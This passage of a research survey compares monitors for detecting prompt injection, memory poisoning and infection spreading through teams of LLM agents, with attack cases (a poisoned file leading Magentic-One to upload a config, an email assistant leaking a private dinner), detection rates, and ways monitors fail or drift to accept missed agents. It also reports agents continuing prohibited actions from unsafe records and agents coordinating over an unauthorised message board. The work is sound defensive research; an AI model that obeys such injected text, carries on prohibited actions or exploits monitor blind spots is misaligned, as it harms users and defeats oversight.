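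TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's agent that looks for security flaws in software. Staff playing the attacker made 140 runs depart from the agent's usual workflow, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Liu and colleagues call the result an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is a true-positive rate, because it counts only the attacked runs. They don't say how many of the company's healthy runs TraceAegis flagged. They also report no running time or cost for any of the tests, although every run that passes the sequence check needs at least one call to a language model.

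### One sequence of calls, once as an attack and once as a rare request

Imagine that the retailer trains a check of this kind on a thousand warranty claims. In all of them the agent reads the claim, opens the customer's record, checks the warranty and replies. A new claim then produces this sequence:

read claim → open record → check warranty → open record → send reply

In the attack, hidden text in the attachment causes the agent to open a stranger's record and copy the address into the reply. In the legitimate case, the faulty kettle was a present and the warranty is registered to the buyer, so the agent has to open the buyer's record to confirm the date of purchase.

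The check flags both runs because the agent also opens a record after checking the warranty, whereas in the thousand training claims it opened records only beforehand. Since both runs fail on order, the monitor never compares the reasons for opening the second record, and the true alarm looks the same as the false one.

The retailer could add some gift claims to the training runs. Agents would then open records both before and after the warranty check, so the two tools would move to the same level and the sequence would pass in both the gift claim and the attack. Telling the two runs apart would depend on the rule about which records the agent may open. If the rule accepts any account named in the claim's documents, both runs pass, because the hidden text names the stranger's account. If it accepts only the claimant and the buyer on a gift receipt, the gift claim passes and the attack fails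 the check.

The rule may also leave out gift receipts. The language model that merges rules for TraceAegis is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most runs and remove outliers. If only three claims in a thousand involve a gift receipt, the model may treat it as an outlier, and the second check would again flag both runs.

*DriftNet* (2026) reports similar errors in real tests of a neural network that looks for prompt injection in whole trajectories. The network raised 14 false alarms on healthy runs, including six on coding tasks and six on web tasks. Some of these runs involved security patches, cleanup commands and log inspections, which resemble what an intruder does after breaking in. Others involved ordinary visits to external websites. The network gave 12 of the 14 runs a probability of attack above 99%, so raising the alarm threshold to 99% would have removed only two false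 alarms.

### Combining measurements with text

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors teams of agents using information that a sequence of tool calls omits, including how long each step took and what the agents wrote to each other. The software logs every call the team makes to a model or a tool. For each agent's turn, it calculates 35 measurements, such as duration, number of tokens, tool failures and repeated actions. It also converts the text of each model response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.

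The baseline consists of autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. One handles the measurements, another the text, and a third combines the compressed versions of both. They train only on healthy runs, so they should reconstruct unusual runs less well. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

score = average of (actual value − reconstructed value)²

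If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A language model then reads the log and classifies the run as healthy, biased, a hallucination (an agent invented facts), or one of three kinds of attack. A second language model tries to identify the agent where the problem started.

Solomon and colleagues tested this on seven applications, in which teams of three to five agents planned trips, wrote stories or Instagram posts, or summarised home inspections. For each application, they simulated more than 2,000 healthy runs and tested the detectors on 100 healthy and 100 abnormal runs. Two of the applications existed only to provoke hallucinations and biased answers.

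In the other five, the researchers staged attacks. Three were direct injections, with the manipulation in the user's own request. One contained false information, another forced the agents into an invalid output format so that they wasted time and tokens, and the third contained a trigger tied to an agent's name. The fourth attack was an indirect injection, in which a malicious web page sent the agents from link to link. The fifth was memory poisoning, in which the researchers planted false entries in a database that the agents consult.

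The researchers trained the autoencoders only on healthy runs but chose each threshold using another 100 healthy and 100 abnormal runs. The thresholds therefore already suited the kind of failure in the test. An operator facing an unknown attack would have no examples of it for setting a threshold.

The comparison methods included a language model as judge (GPT-4o), the same model with search tools, and LogBERT, an older detector that learns the order of events in a log. These are the rates for the combined autoencoder and the plain judge, with GPT-4o mini running the agents:

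| Failure | LumiMAS: true-positive rate | LumiMAS: false-positive rate | Judge: true-positive rate | Judge: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Direct injection | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Indirect injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Memory poisoning | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

Across all seven failure scenarios, counting the three direct injections separately, LumiMAS had an average true-positive rate of 77% and a false-positive rate of 27%. It was much faster than the methods based on language models, taking 0.057 seconds to score a log while the fastest of them took more than eight seconds, and it used no tokens. The 0.057 seconds covers only the calculation, and the tests didn't measure the detection delay.

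LumiMAS got its best results on the indirect injection, but that attack left an obvious trace because the agents kept following links. LogBERT, which looks only at the order of events, did slightly better, detecting 97% of attacked runs and flagging 5% of healthy ones. An instruction to copy one address into a reply would leave a much fainter trace. Memory poisoning is closer to that case, since the agents do their usual work with false information. On this attack, the combined autoencoder did worse than chance, flagging healthy runs more often than poisoned ones. The autoencoder that used only text detected 71% of poisoned runs and flagged 28% of healthy ones.

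The ranking of the methods also changed with the platform that ran the agents. When false information reached the trip planner on CrewAI, the combined autoencoder caught 88% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 24%. On LangGraph, another platform, it caught 74% of attacks of the same kind at a false-positive rate of 38%, while the judge caught all of them at a false-positive rate of only 10%. An operator would therefore have to repeat the comparison on its own system before choosing a method.

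### What the classification stage adds

The language model that classifies the alarms can also dismiss an alarm by labelling the run healthy. Solomon and colleagues found that this cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. For the combined autoencoder on CrewAI, the average false-positive rate fell from 28% to 10%, while the true-positive rate fell from 76% to 68%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm therefore rose from 2.7 to 6.8. If 5% of runs were compromised, as in the retailer's test, precision would rise from about 13% to 26%.

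Adding the classifier removes most of the speed advantage. Decisions that used it took about 7 to 13 seconds and 5,600 to 43,000 tokens, depending on the application. But the classifier runs only after the autoencoder raises an alarm, so the total time and token use depend on the number of alarms.

The classifier's labels are less reliable than its decisions to dismiss an alarm. It recognised 95% of healthy runs and 78% of biased ones, but tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that a manipulated agent often drifts from its task in coherent language, much like an agent making an ordinary mistake.

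Such an error doesn't cancel the alarm, because a hallucination also counts as an anomaly, but it can lead to the wrong repair, such as rerunning the task without removing a poisoned database entry.

### Drawing the run as a graph

When several agents work together, a chain of messages can do damage even if each message looks harmless. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to catch such chains by representing a run as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. The monitor builds the graph from a stream of logged events while the agents work.

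Its picture of normal behaviour comes from the system's configuration, including each agent's role and tools, rather than from past runs. A language model reads the configuration and lists the paths that work should take and the paths that an attack might take. Security experts then correct the lists. He and colleagues considered treating every path outside the expected ones as an attack, but rejected this because it would cause many false alarms.

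During a run, one model checks the nodes for manipulated prompts and invented tool calls, and a separate tool checks the edges for injected instructions. The monitor also compares the path through the graph with its list of attack paths. If the path matches one, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks with a lower threshold for suspicion. If these still find nothing, it passes the case to a person. The monitor's report names the agent or tool at fault, or the whole chain of steps, and suggests a repair. The monitor does not calculate an overall score.

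The first demonstration used an email assistant in which one agent sorted incoming mail, another summarised important messages, and a third answered the rest. In one attack, the attacker emailed the assistant asking it to forward someone else a message with a malicious link, and it did. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the user's calendar and revealed a private dinner.

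These attacks follow the same paths as ordinary automatic replies, so only the content of the messages can distinguish them. Under the design, a normal reply that takes a path on the attack list gets the stricter check, and if that check finds nothing, the case goes to a person. If this procedure were followed literally, staff would have to review every routine reply that the assistant was meant to handle for them.

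The second demonstration used Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. A user asks the team to open a file. According to a false error message in the file, the agents must run a script to see its contents. The file also contains a forged conversation in which an agent warns about the danger and the user approves. The agents run the script, which uploads a configuration file to an outside server. The graph links the file, the coordinating agent and the agent that runs code in one chain, so an investigator can trace the upload back to the file.

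He and colleagues state that the monitor detected the attacks in both systems, and they call the cases strong empirical support. But they report no number of runs, true-positive or false-positive rate, comparison with another method or measured cost, so the cases illustrate the design but don't measure its performance. They acknowledge that detection depends on the quality of the rules, that the overseeing language model can itself make mistakes or be deceived by an attack, and that long runs may be expensive to analyse.

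### Staged anomalies and changing work

The tests of TraceAegis and LumiMAS show that tool calls and logs are often enough to separate staged anomalies from staged normal work. For the clinic agent, Liu and colleagues wrote the symptom descriptions behind the normal runs and created many of the abnormal runs by slightly altering normal tasks or tool responses. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a language model to find the step where a run goes wrong, also produces its anomalies by altering correct runs. Real attackers may leave different traces, and real customers certainly make requests that these tests don't include.

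Changes the operator makes to the system can also cause false alarms. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner a new tool that checks the weather, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. The detector still caught every attack, but only because it flagged almost everything. Rewording one agent's description raised the false-positive rate only to 27%.

Retraining takes about five minutes on a graphics card, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting enough runs with the new tool and making sure that none of them is compromised probably takes longer. TraceAegis similarly requires labelled templates for each scenario, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026). The same paper mentions another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, that flagged two thirds of the benign data.

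A detector with a low false-positive rate on one kind of material may have a high one on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that search text for prompt injections. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another. In the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69% of the tasks. An operator who relied on the email figure would have underestimated the false-positive rate on these tool outputs by a factor of at least 25. Other detectors flagged almost none of them. These figures don't apply to monitors that examine whole runs.

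Even when an agent's work never changes, the tests are too small to establish very low error rates. LumiMAS, using its classifier, flagged none of the 100 healthy runs in the Instagram test, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. To show that a monitor reaches the rate of one in 25,000 needed for Anthropic's evaluation runs, an operator would need about 75,000 healthy runs with no false alarms. The operator would have to repeat the test after adding a tool, such as one for weather.

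## Experiments that isolate infected agents within a group

LumiMAS and SentinelAgent, which monitor teams of agents, can identify the agent where a problem started. By then the problem may have spread to other agents, because agents in a team read one another's messages and build on them.

Suppose the retailer splits the work on each warranty claim among three agents. One reads the attachments, another looks up accounts, and a third writes the reply. The reading agent finds the hidden instruction and repeats it in its summary as a requirement that the reply list the address of every account named in the claim. The lookup agent never sees the attachment, but it follows the summary, opens the other customers' records and sends them to the writing agent with the same requirement. If the monitor now isolates only the reading agent, the instruction is still in the other two agents' contexts,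 and either of them can pass it on.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an infected agent as one that the attacker doesn't control directly and that gives an acceptable answer at first and a wrong or harmful one later. The researchers let attackers act for one round of messages, then compared a defence against the attackers alone with a defence against both attackers and infected agents. When the infected agents remained, the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds was 30% higher in an attack through tools and 11% higher in an attack through memory. The definition also covers a healthy agent that changes a right answer to a wrong one without any outside influence, so some of these infections may be ordinary mistakes.

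### Scoring agents and cutting their links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that scores agents by what they write and whom they exchange messages with. Like SentinelAgent, the monitor represents the team as a graph, but it analyses the graph with a neural network trained on labelled conversations.

After each round, the software converts each agent's messages, and the messages along each link, into numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, and calculates the probability that the agent is under attack. Before the next round, the software removes all outgoing links from agents flagged as under attack, so they can still read messages but no other agent reads theirs.

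Wang and colleagues tested four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star with one central agent, and random links. The agents ran on five models from 2024. In the injection attack, some agents were told to argue for false answers to quiz questions. In the tool attack, malicious instructions reached an agent through its tools. In the memory attack, false entries were put into an attacking agent's memory.

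The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds, measured as the share of agents that give wrong or malicious output. Each figure is the average of the published results for the five models. The figures for the injection attack are for common-sense questions.

| Layout | Injection: no defence | Injection: G-Safeguard | Tools: no defence | Tools: G-Safeguard | Memory: no defence | Memory: G-Safeguard |
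|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48% | 29% | 37% | 28% | 31% | 18% |
| Tree | 48% | 31% | 41% | 29% | 31% | 15% |
| Star | 55% | 30% | 40% | 21% | 35% | 18% |
| Random | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% | 30% | 16% |

The rate includes ordinary mistakes, and on the common-sense questions it was already 25% to 28% in the opening round, before the messages had spread. G-Safeguard therefore removed most of the increase that the injection attack caused. False answers spread further in the star and random layouts than in the chain and tree, and the monitor made a larger difference there.

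The monitor failed in some cases that the averages don't show. In the tool attack, groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the monitor in all four layouts. In the chain, for example, the attack success rate rose from 21% to 29%. The rate rose in eight of the 100 combinations of model, layout and test, which also include exam questions and school mathematics.

Wang and colleagues report how accurately G-Safeguard recognised attackers. In the memory attack, most results were above 75%, even for the models on which it did worst. In a team whose agents had different roles, accuracy was above 80%. These figures don't show how many healthy agents G-Safeguard silenced. If accuracy counts every agent, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 87.5% in a group of eight with one attacker.

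Wang and colleagues trained the network on groups of eight agents, all running GPT-4o mini, then applied it to groups of 20 to 80 agents without retraining. After three rounds, attack success was between 23% and 51% without G-Safeguard and between 0% and 12% with it. The 12% was in the group of 65 agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard cannot prevent the first infections, because some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker.

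### Labelling attackers and infected agents separately

INFA-Guard adds a second score, so its network calculates both the probability that an agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. The network's input includes the agent's latest message, the change since the previous message and the average of all messages so far. An agent that suddenly argues for a different answer therefore gives the network different input from one that has argued for that answer all along.

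The software also checks infection labels against the layout of the group. An infection has to arrive through a link, so an infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent as a neighbour. If the network labels an agent as infected and the agent has no such neighbour, the software withdraws the label if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection score is not rising noticeably. Otherwise, the software looks for a source that it has missed.

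To measure the rise, the software smooths the score:

new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × old average

If a seemingly healthy agent's average is 0.10 and its latest score is 0.40, the new average is 0.19. This increase of 0.09 exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the software searches the agent's neighbours for the one with the highest attack score and the one with the highest infection score, then labels whichever of the two has the higher score. A latest score about 0.17 above the old average is enough to start this search.

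This rule catches a source before the network has detected it, but it can also spread a false alarm. The published version sets no minimum score for the neighbour, so if a healthy agent's score jumps for a harmless reason, the software labels that agent's most suspicious neighbour even if all its neighbours are healthy. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often INFA-Guard mislabels an agent.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attack score, including that agent's role, memory and tools. A language model rewrites each infected agent's reply to remove malicious or misleading content. All links between agents remain. In a team of specialists, though, the copy would have the wrong job. The retailer, for example, could lose its lookup agent and end up with two agents that write replies.

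Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard and other monitors on the same kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates after three rounds in random layouts:

| Test | GPT-4o mini: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common sense | 59% | 32% | 23% | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| Injection, exam questions | 41% | 18% | 15% | 58% | 23% | 20% |
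| Injection, mathematics | 18% | 7% | 7% | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Tools | 68% | 13% | 2% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Memory | 38% | 18% | 6% | 44% | 13% | 9% |

The defences also improved the groups' joint decisions. With GPT-4o mini, the majority answer to the common-sense questions was right in 42% of tasks without a defence, 68% with G-Safeguard and 77% with INFA-Guard. The published percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per test, so the difference between the two monitors is about five tasks. INFA-Guard also reduced attack success in larger groups, from 21% to 9% with 20 agents and from 17% to 9% with 50.

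Part of the improvement may come from the model that rewrites the replies. That model was GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o mini agents it corrected, and its instructions include "Give the correct answer, taking into account the other agents' responses". It could therefore have answered some of the quiz questions itself, which would raise the score without curing any agent. When agents book trips or handle claims, there is often no single correct answer for the model to supply.

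The rate after three rounds also leaves out agents that misbehaved earlier and then recovered. *Cowpox* (2025), a proposal for making groups of image-reading agents immune to infection, counts currently infected agents separately from those that have ever been infected. An agent that sends customer data to a stranger in the first round and has recovered by the third would appear only in the cumulative count.

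### An epidemic model of agents

Tests that last three rounds can't show whether an infection would eventually die out. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. The paper followed reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board in July.

In the model, an agent working on a task is in one of four states:

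- **Susceptible:** its context is clean.
- **Exposed:** it has received unsafe material but hasn't acted on it.
- **Infected:** it acts on the material and can pass it on.
- **Recovered:** it has corrected itself, or someone has isolated or reset it.

An agent can also become infected without contact, which is how the first case arises. Recovery doesn't bring immunity, so a reset agent can become susceptible again. All these changes happen in the agent's context, and the model's weights stay the same.

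If all agents are alike, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects is

R₀ = contacts per round × chance of infection per contact / rate of recovery or isolation

Above 1, a single case can grow into a large outbreak. Below 1, chains of infection tend to end after a few agents.

Wu and colleagues tested agents only on a single handoff. They did not estimate the rates of contact and recovery or simulate an outbreak. They gave each agent the record of an unfinished task in which another model, altered to refuse less, was about to take a prohibited action. The agent received only the message "Continue". The table compares how often agents carried out the prohibited action after this handoff, on a normal task, and after a direct request for the same harm.

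| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unsafe record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never cause harm on their own often continued harm already under way. Each percentage comes from only 20 scenarios with one run each, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The software also presented the record as the agent's own earlier work, which might be more persuasive than a message from a colleague.

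If the handoff rates did apply to real messages, an infected agent would need to reach an average of only 1.1 to 2.5 others while infected for R₀ to exceed 1. Wu and colleagues warn against inferring R₀ directly from these rates, because an agent that carries out a harmful action once doesn't necessarily pass the plan on.

Shortening the record changed the result sharply. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm when it received 25%, 50% or 75% of the unsafe record, but its agents hadn't recovered, and they ran out of time or left the task unresolved. With GLM-5.3 Flash, all six harmful results occurred among the 22 shortened records that ended in a complete tool call, and none among the 38 that ended in reasoning or ordinary text. An operator could therefore try removing pending actions whenever one agent hands work to another.

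The researchers also checked whether separate test runs can communicate. Using mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, they started a small server in one container and read its files from another over the default network. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. No model took part and the researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that the path exists, but not that an agent would find it.

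### How fast isolation has to be

Wu and colleagues combine recovery and isolation in one rate. Separating them gives a target for a monitor. Suppose that each infected agent infects β others per round, that a share γ of infected agents recovers by itself in each round, and that the monitor isolates a share δ. While most agents are still healthy, the number of infected agents changes by

change per round = (β − γ − δ) × number infected

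The number falls if δ is greater than β − γ. With a constant chance of isolation, the average time until the monitor isolates an infected agent that doesn't recover first is 1/δ rounds, so the condition becomes

average time to isolation < 1 / (β − γ)

With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the monitor has to isolate more than half of the infected agents per round for their number to fall, so the average time before isolation must be under two rounds. Without isolation, ten infected agents would become about 580 after ten rounds. There would be 26 if isolation took 2.5 rounds on average, and only three or four if it took 1.7.

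This assumes that the monitor eventually finds every infected agent. An agent it never finds infects β / γ others before recovering, or six in this example. If the monitor misses a share m of infected agents, those agents alone produce 6 × m new infections for each existing infection. If m exceeds a sixth, the infection keeps spreading even if the monitor isolates all the others immediately. The monitor must therefore catch at least 83% of infected agents, and faster detection can't compensate for a lower true-positive rate.

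There may be less time to isolate infected agents in real groups than in this example. In the unprotected groups of 20 to 80 agents that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of affected agents grew by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 between the first and second rounds. The original attackers caused some of that growth. But if the infected agents doubled in number every round without the attackers' help, β − γ would be 1, and the monitor would have to isolate them in less than one round on average, leaving little time for a person to review each alarm first.

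Few studies measure both rates on agents. *AgentWorm* (2026), for example, measures infection with real agents but assumes a recovery rate of 5% per cycle when it projects the spread. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fits epidemic models to the spread of alarm through simulated crowds. Its individual runs determine the ratio of the two rates fairly well, but not the rates themselves. An operator with such data could calculate the largest tolerable share of missed agents, which depends only on the ratio, but the time limit would remain uncertain. If β were 0.3 and γ 0.05, the ratio would still be six, but the monitor would have four rounds instead of two.

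An average β also hides large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that the most infectious 20% of infected agents in its runs caused about 62% of infections. Among agents infected well before the end of a run, 43% infected no other agents. The paper suggests checking the output of the most widely read agents, which could prevent far more infections than checking the same number of agents at random. It also found that each infected agent infected fewer others as healthy agents ran out, so the growth formula overstates the spread late in an outbreak.

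Results from one layout may not apply to another. A LessWrong post, *architecture matters for multi agent security*, tested how a team's design affects its misuse on three sets of tasks. The safest layout in one environment was the riskiest in another.

### The cost to cooperation between healthy agents

Another way to reduce β is to make every agent more suspicious, without identifying the infected ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had processed two messages, an attacker told one of them to cause an explosion. The researchers counted how often an agent eventually ordered the dangerous mixture.

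One study compared two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. Safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories in which the agent had already refused a malicious request. In the active versions, the agent also tried to stop malicious instructions from spreading, for example by warning its colleagues. Without a defence, 76.7% of the simulations ended without the dangerous action. The figure was 83.3% with passive vaccines, 87.2% with passive instructions, 87.8% with active instructions and 90% with active vaccines.

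To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and recorded whether the agents followed them. The 5,400 trials covered every combination of 30 agent histories, six models, six instructions and five conditions (the four defences and no defence). Peigné and colleagues concluded that the defences tend to reduce cooperation. With some models, the agents that best resisted the attack also tended to be more suspicious of harmless requests.

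These defences change how all agents behave, so the study doesn't measure how much work a group loses when an agent is isolated. But it does include a test without attackers, which the main experiments on G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard lack. Those experiments therefore can't show how much work a healthy group loses when a monitor silences or replaces a member by mistake. Unusual but harmless requests would be a good test, because they probably cause many of a monitor's false alarms.

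### Removing an agent, cutting a link or repairing in place

Removing an agent stops all its messages, including those it would send through links the monitor hasn't detected. The group also loses the agent's work and vote. If the monitor removes healthy agents by mistake, the remaining attackers have fewer opponents.

Cutting a single link does less damage to the group, but it may not stop the infection. If an agent has six equally busy links and β is 0.6, cutting one reduces β to 0.5, which is still five times the recovery rate in the example. G-Safeguard therefore cuts all of a flagged agent's outgoing links. In a chain, even one cut can split the group, because every agent after the cut stops receiving work from those before it.

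Repairing an infected agent in place keeps its role and links but can leave malicious text in its context or memory. INFA-Guard rewrites the agent's reply and relies on messages from healthy agents to bring it back to the right answer in later rounds. Until then, the monitor may have to intervene again if the text remains. If the rewriting model misses a malicious instruction in the reply, the agent passes it on through its links, which are still open.

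Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of AgentXposed, a monitor that questions agents to uncover hidden intentions. One version removes the agents it identifies, and the other tries to guide them back to their task. Most comparisons between monitors change both the detector and the response, but this one changes only the response. Guidance left fewer misbehaving agents in six of the ten tests, and removal in four. Both did worse than no defence in the mathematics test with GPT-4o mini, where 18% of agents gave wrong answers without a defence, 27% with guidance and 36% with removal.

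Zhou and colleagues also tested INFA-Guard without its own method of repair. This hurt performance more than removing any other component. Attack success rose to 12.9%, and the group made the right decision in 86.5% of tasks. The researchers take this as evidence that replacing attackers and correcting infected agents works better than cutting links. The result supports that conclusion for quiz-like tasks, where a second model can rewrite a wrong answer and nothing irreversible happens between rounds.

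If an agent can send money or data outside the group, none of these measures is enough by itself if it leaves the agent's tools available. An operator could withdraw the tools and cut the outgoing links as soon as the score rises, then clean the agent's context and memory before restoring either. The agent would miss a few rounds of work, but the other agents would not read its messages until the repair was finished.

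## Experiments that detect compromise from a model's internal activity

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard assess agents by what they write, so they can miss an agent that has absorbed a false instruction but still writes plausible messages. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AcMAS, a monitor that instead uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

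A model computes activations before it produces each word, and these activations contain information that may never appear in the output. In the warranty case, the agent's log still looked ordinary at step six, but the agent had just read the hidden instruction, which may already have changed the model's activations.

To read activations, the monitor needs access to the running model. An operator has this access if it runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it depends on the developer to monitor activations, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers. Xu and colleagues argue that local models often handle the most sensitive work, because privacy rules keep sensitive data in-house.

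### Measuring the distance from normal

AcMAS scores an agent's response using the model's last-layer activations at the response's last token, so it can score the response only after the model has written it. Scoring takes about three milliseconds, and the operator can still hold back the message or tool call until it finishes.

To build the baseline, the software collects activations from healthy runs, divides each set by its length so that only its direction counts, and averages the results:

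centre = average of (activations / length of activations)

It then measures how far each new response points away from the centre:

divergence = 1 − cosine similarity of activations and centre

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

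When agents work in rounds, the monitor also updates the centre after each round, using only the agents it has just judged healthy:

new centre = 0.7 × old centre + 0.3 × average of the agents judged healthy

When agents work at their own pace, the centre stays fixed.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two healthy runs have the activations (3, 4) and (8, 6), whose lengths are 5 and 10. Dividing each activation by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The centre is the average of these, (0.7, 0.7).

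An agent with the activations (7, 24) has a length of 25, and its direction is (0.28, 0.96). The centre's length is 0.99, so the similarity is

(0.28 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.7) / 0.99 = 0.877

The divergence is 0.123, just enough for an alarm. An agent with the activations (5, 12) has a divergence of 0.075 and passes.

### Tests on subtle attacks

Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of attack, all written to look harmless. In the prompt injections, false information imitated the style of ordinary text. For example, one passage meant to convince agents that hertz do not measure pitch explained that pitch perception depends on more than frequency. In the tool attack, a search for a note about a budget returned a request to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. In the memory attack, planted entries contained false claims, such as that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March.

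The table gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B running the agents.

| Attack | AcMAS, in rounds | G-Safeguard, in rounds | AcMAS, own pace | G-Safeguard, own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common sense | 95% / 4% | 82% / 20% | 94% / 5% | 55% / 45% |
| Injection, mathematics | 95% / 5% | 80% / 23% | 94% / 6% | 52% / 47% |
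| Tools | 93% / 6% | 78% / 26% | 92% / 7% | 49% / 50% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG benchmark | 95% / 4% | 81% / 22% | 94% / 5% | 51% / 48% |
| Memory, multi-step questions | 94% / 5% | 79% / 25% | 93% / 6% | 50% / 49% |

G-Safeguard analyses messages round by round. When messages weren't organised into rounds, it flagged healthy agents about as often as compromised ones, so its alarms were almost no help in telling them apart. AcMAS scores each agent separately, and its performance barely changed. AcMAS's accuracy was also above 97% with three other models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and in groups of 8 to 80 agents.

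The published precision of 93% to 96% is consistent with a test set in which about half the cases are compromised. With a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 4%, precision would be 56% if 5% of cases were compromised and about 0.2% if one in 10,000 were.

The threshold came from labelled examples of the attacks, as it did for LumiMAS. The best value ranged only from 0.10 to 0.14 across the five tests, which suggests that an operator could reuse one value for similar attacks. The narrow range is weaker evidence about attacks that change activations in another way.

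Some of the separation may come from how the researchers set up the attacks. In their memory-poisoning example, they instructed healthy agents to work out the answer with the others and compromised agents to convince the others of their answer. An attacker who can only plant memory entries would not change an agent's instructions, so the activations might differ less in a real attack.

### Correcting an agent instead of isolating it

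When AcMAS raises an alarm, it has the model write the response again while pushing the activations towards the centre:

corrected activations = activations + strength × (centre − activations)

The strength rises from 0 at a divergence of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35. On the multi-step questions, replacing isolation with this correction while keeping the same detector raised the share of tasks the group completed from 68% to 98% and lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 15% to 5%.

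A task counts as completed even if the answer is wrong, but AcMAS also improved accuracy. The group answered 62% of the multi-step questions correctly without an attack, 4% under attack without a defence, and 62% under attack with AcMAS. Such a complete recovery is surprising because, at full strength, the formula replaces the agent's activations with an average that contains nothing specific to the question. The result therefore needs replication. The poisoned entry also stays in memory, as it does when INFA-Guard rewrites a reply.

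Correction takes about 0.19 seconds, so correcting a healthy agent by mistake would probably disrupt its work less than isolating it. The researchers don't report separately how correction changes the answers of healthy agents.

### New tasks and a moving centre

To test whether a centre works on a new task, Xu and colleagues built one from 100 healthy runs on common-sense questions and applied it to the tool and memory tests. They chose this pair of tests because their centres were the furthest from that of the common-sense questions. They then added healthy runs from the new task to the average. These are the false-positive rates:

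| Healthy runs added from the new task | Tool test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first the monitor flagged every healthy agent. The centre evidently reflects the task as well as the agent's health. The old runs also keep the average close to its earlier value. Xu and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 new runs would be enough if the operator discarded the old centre, but the operator would first have to notice that the work had changed.

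A single centre can fail even when the work doesn't change. Suppose an agent does two kinds of task, with activations pointing in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centre lies halfway between them, so each task has a divergence of 0.29 from it, and every run sets off the alarm. An agent that both answers customers and writes code might need one centre for each task.

#### How a missed agent changes the baseline

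Updating the centre lets the monitor follow gradual changes. On the multi-step questions in rounds, turning the updates off lowered the true-positive rate from 95% to 89% and precision from 96% to 85%. But if the monitor misses a compromised agent, updating can also lead it to treat that agent's activity as normal.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the agent with the activations (5, 12) is compromised. Its divergence of 0.075 is below the threshold, so the monitor averages it with the two healthy agents, which gives (0.59, 0.77). The new centre is then

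0.7 × (0.7, 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.59, 0.77) = (0.67, 0.72)

The agent with activations (7, 24) has a divergence of only 0.105 from this centre. The monitor would have flagged it in the previous round, but now does not.

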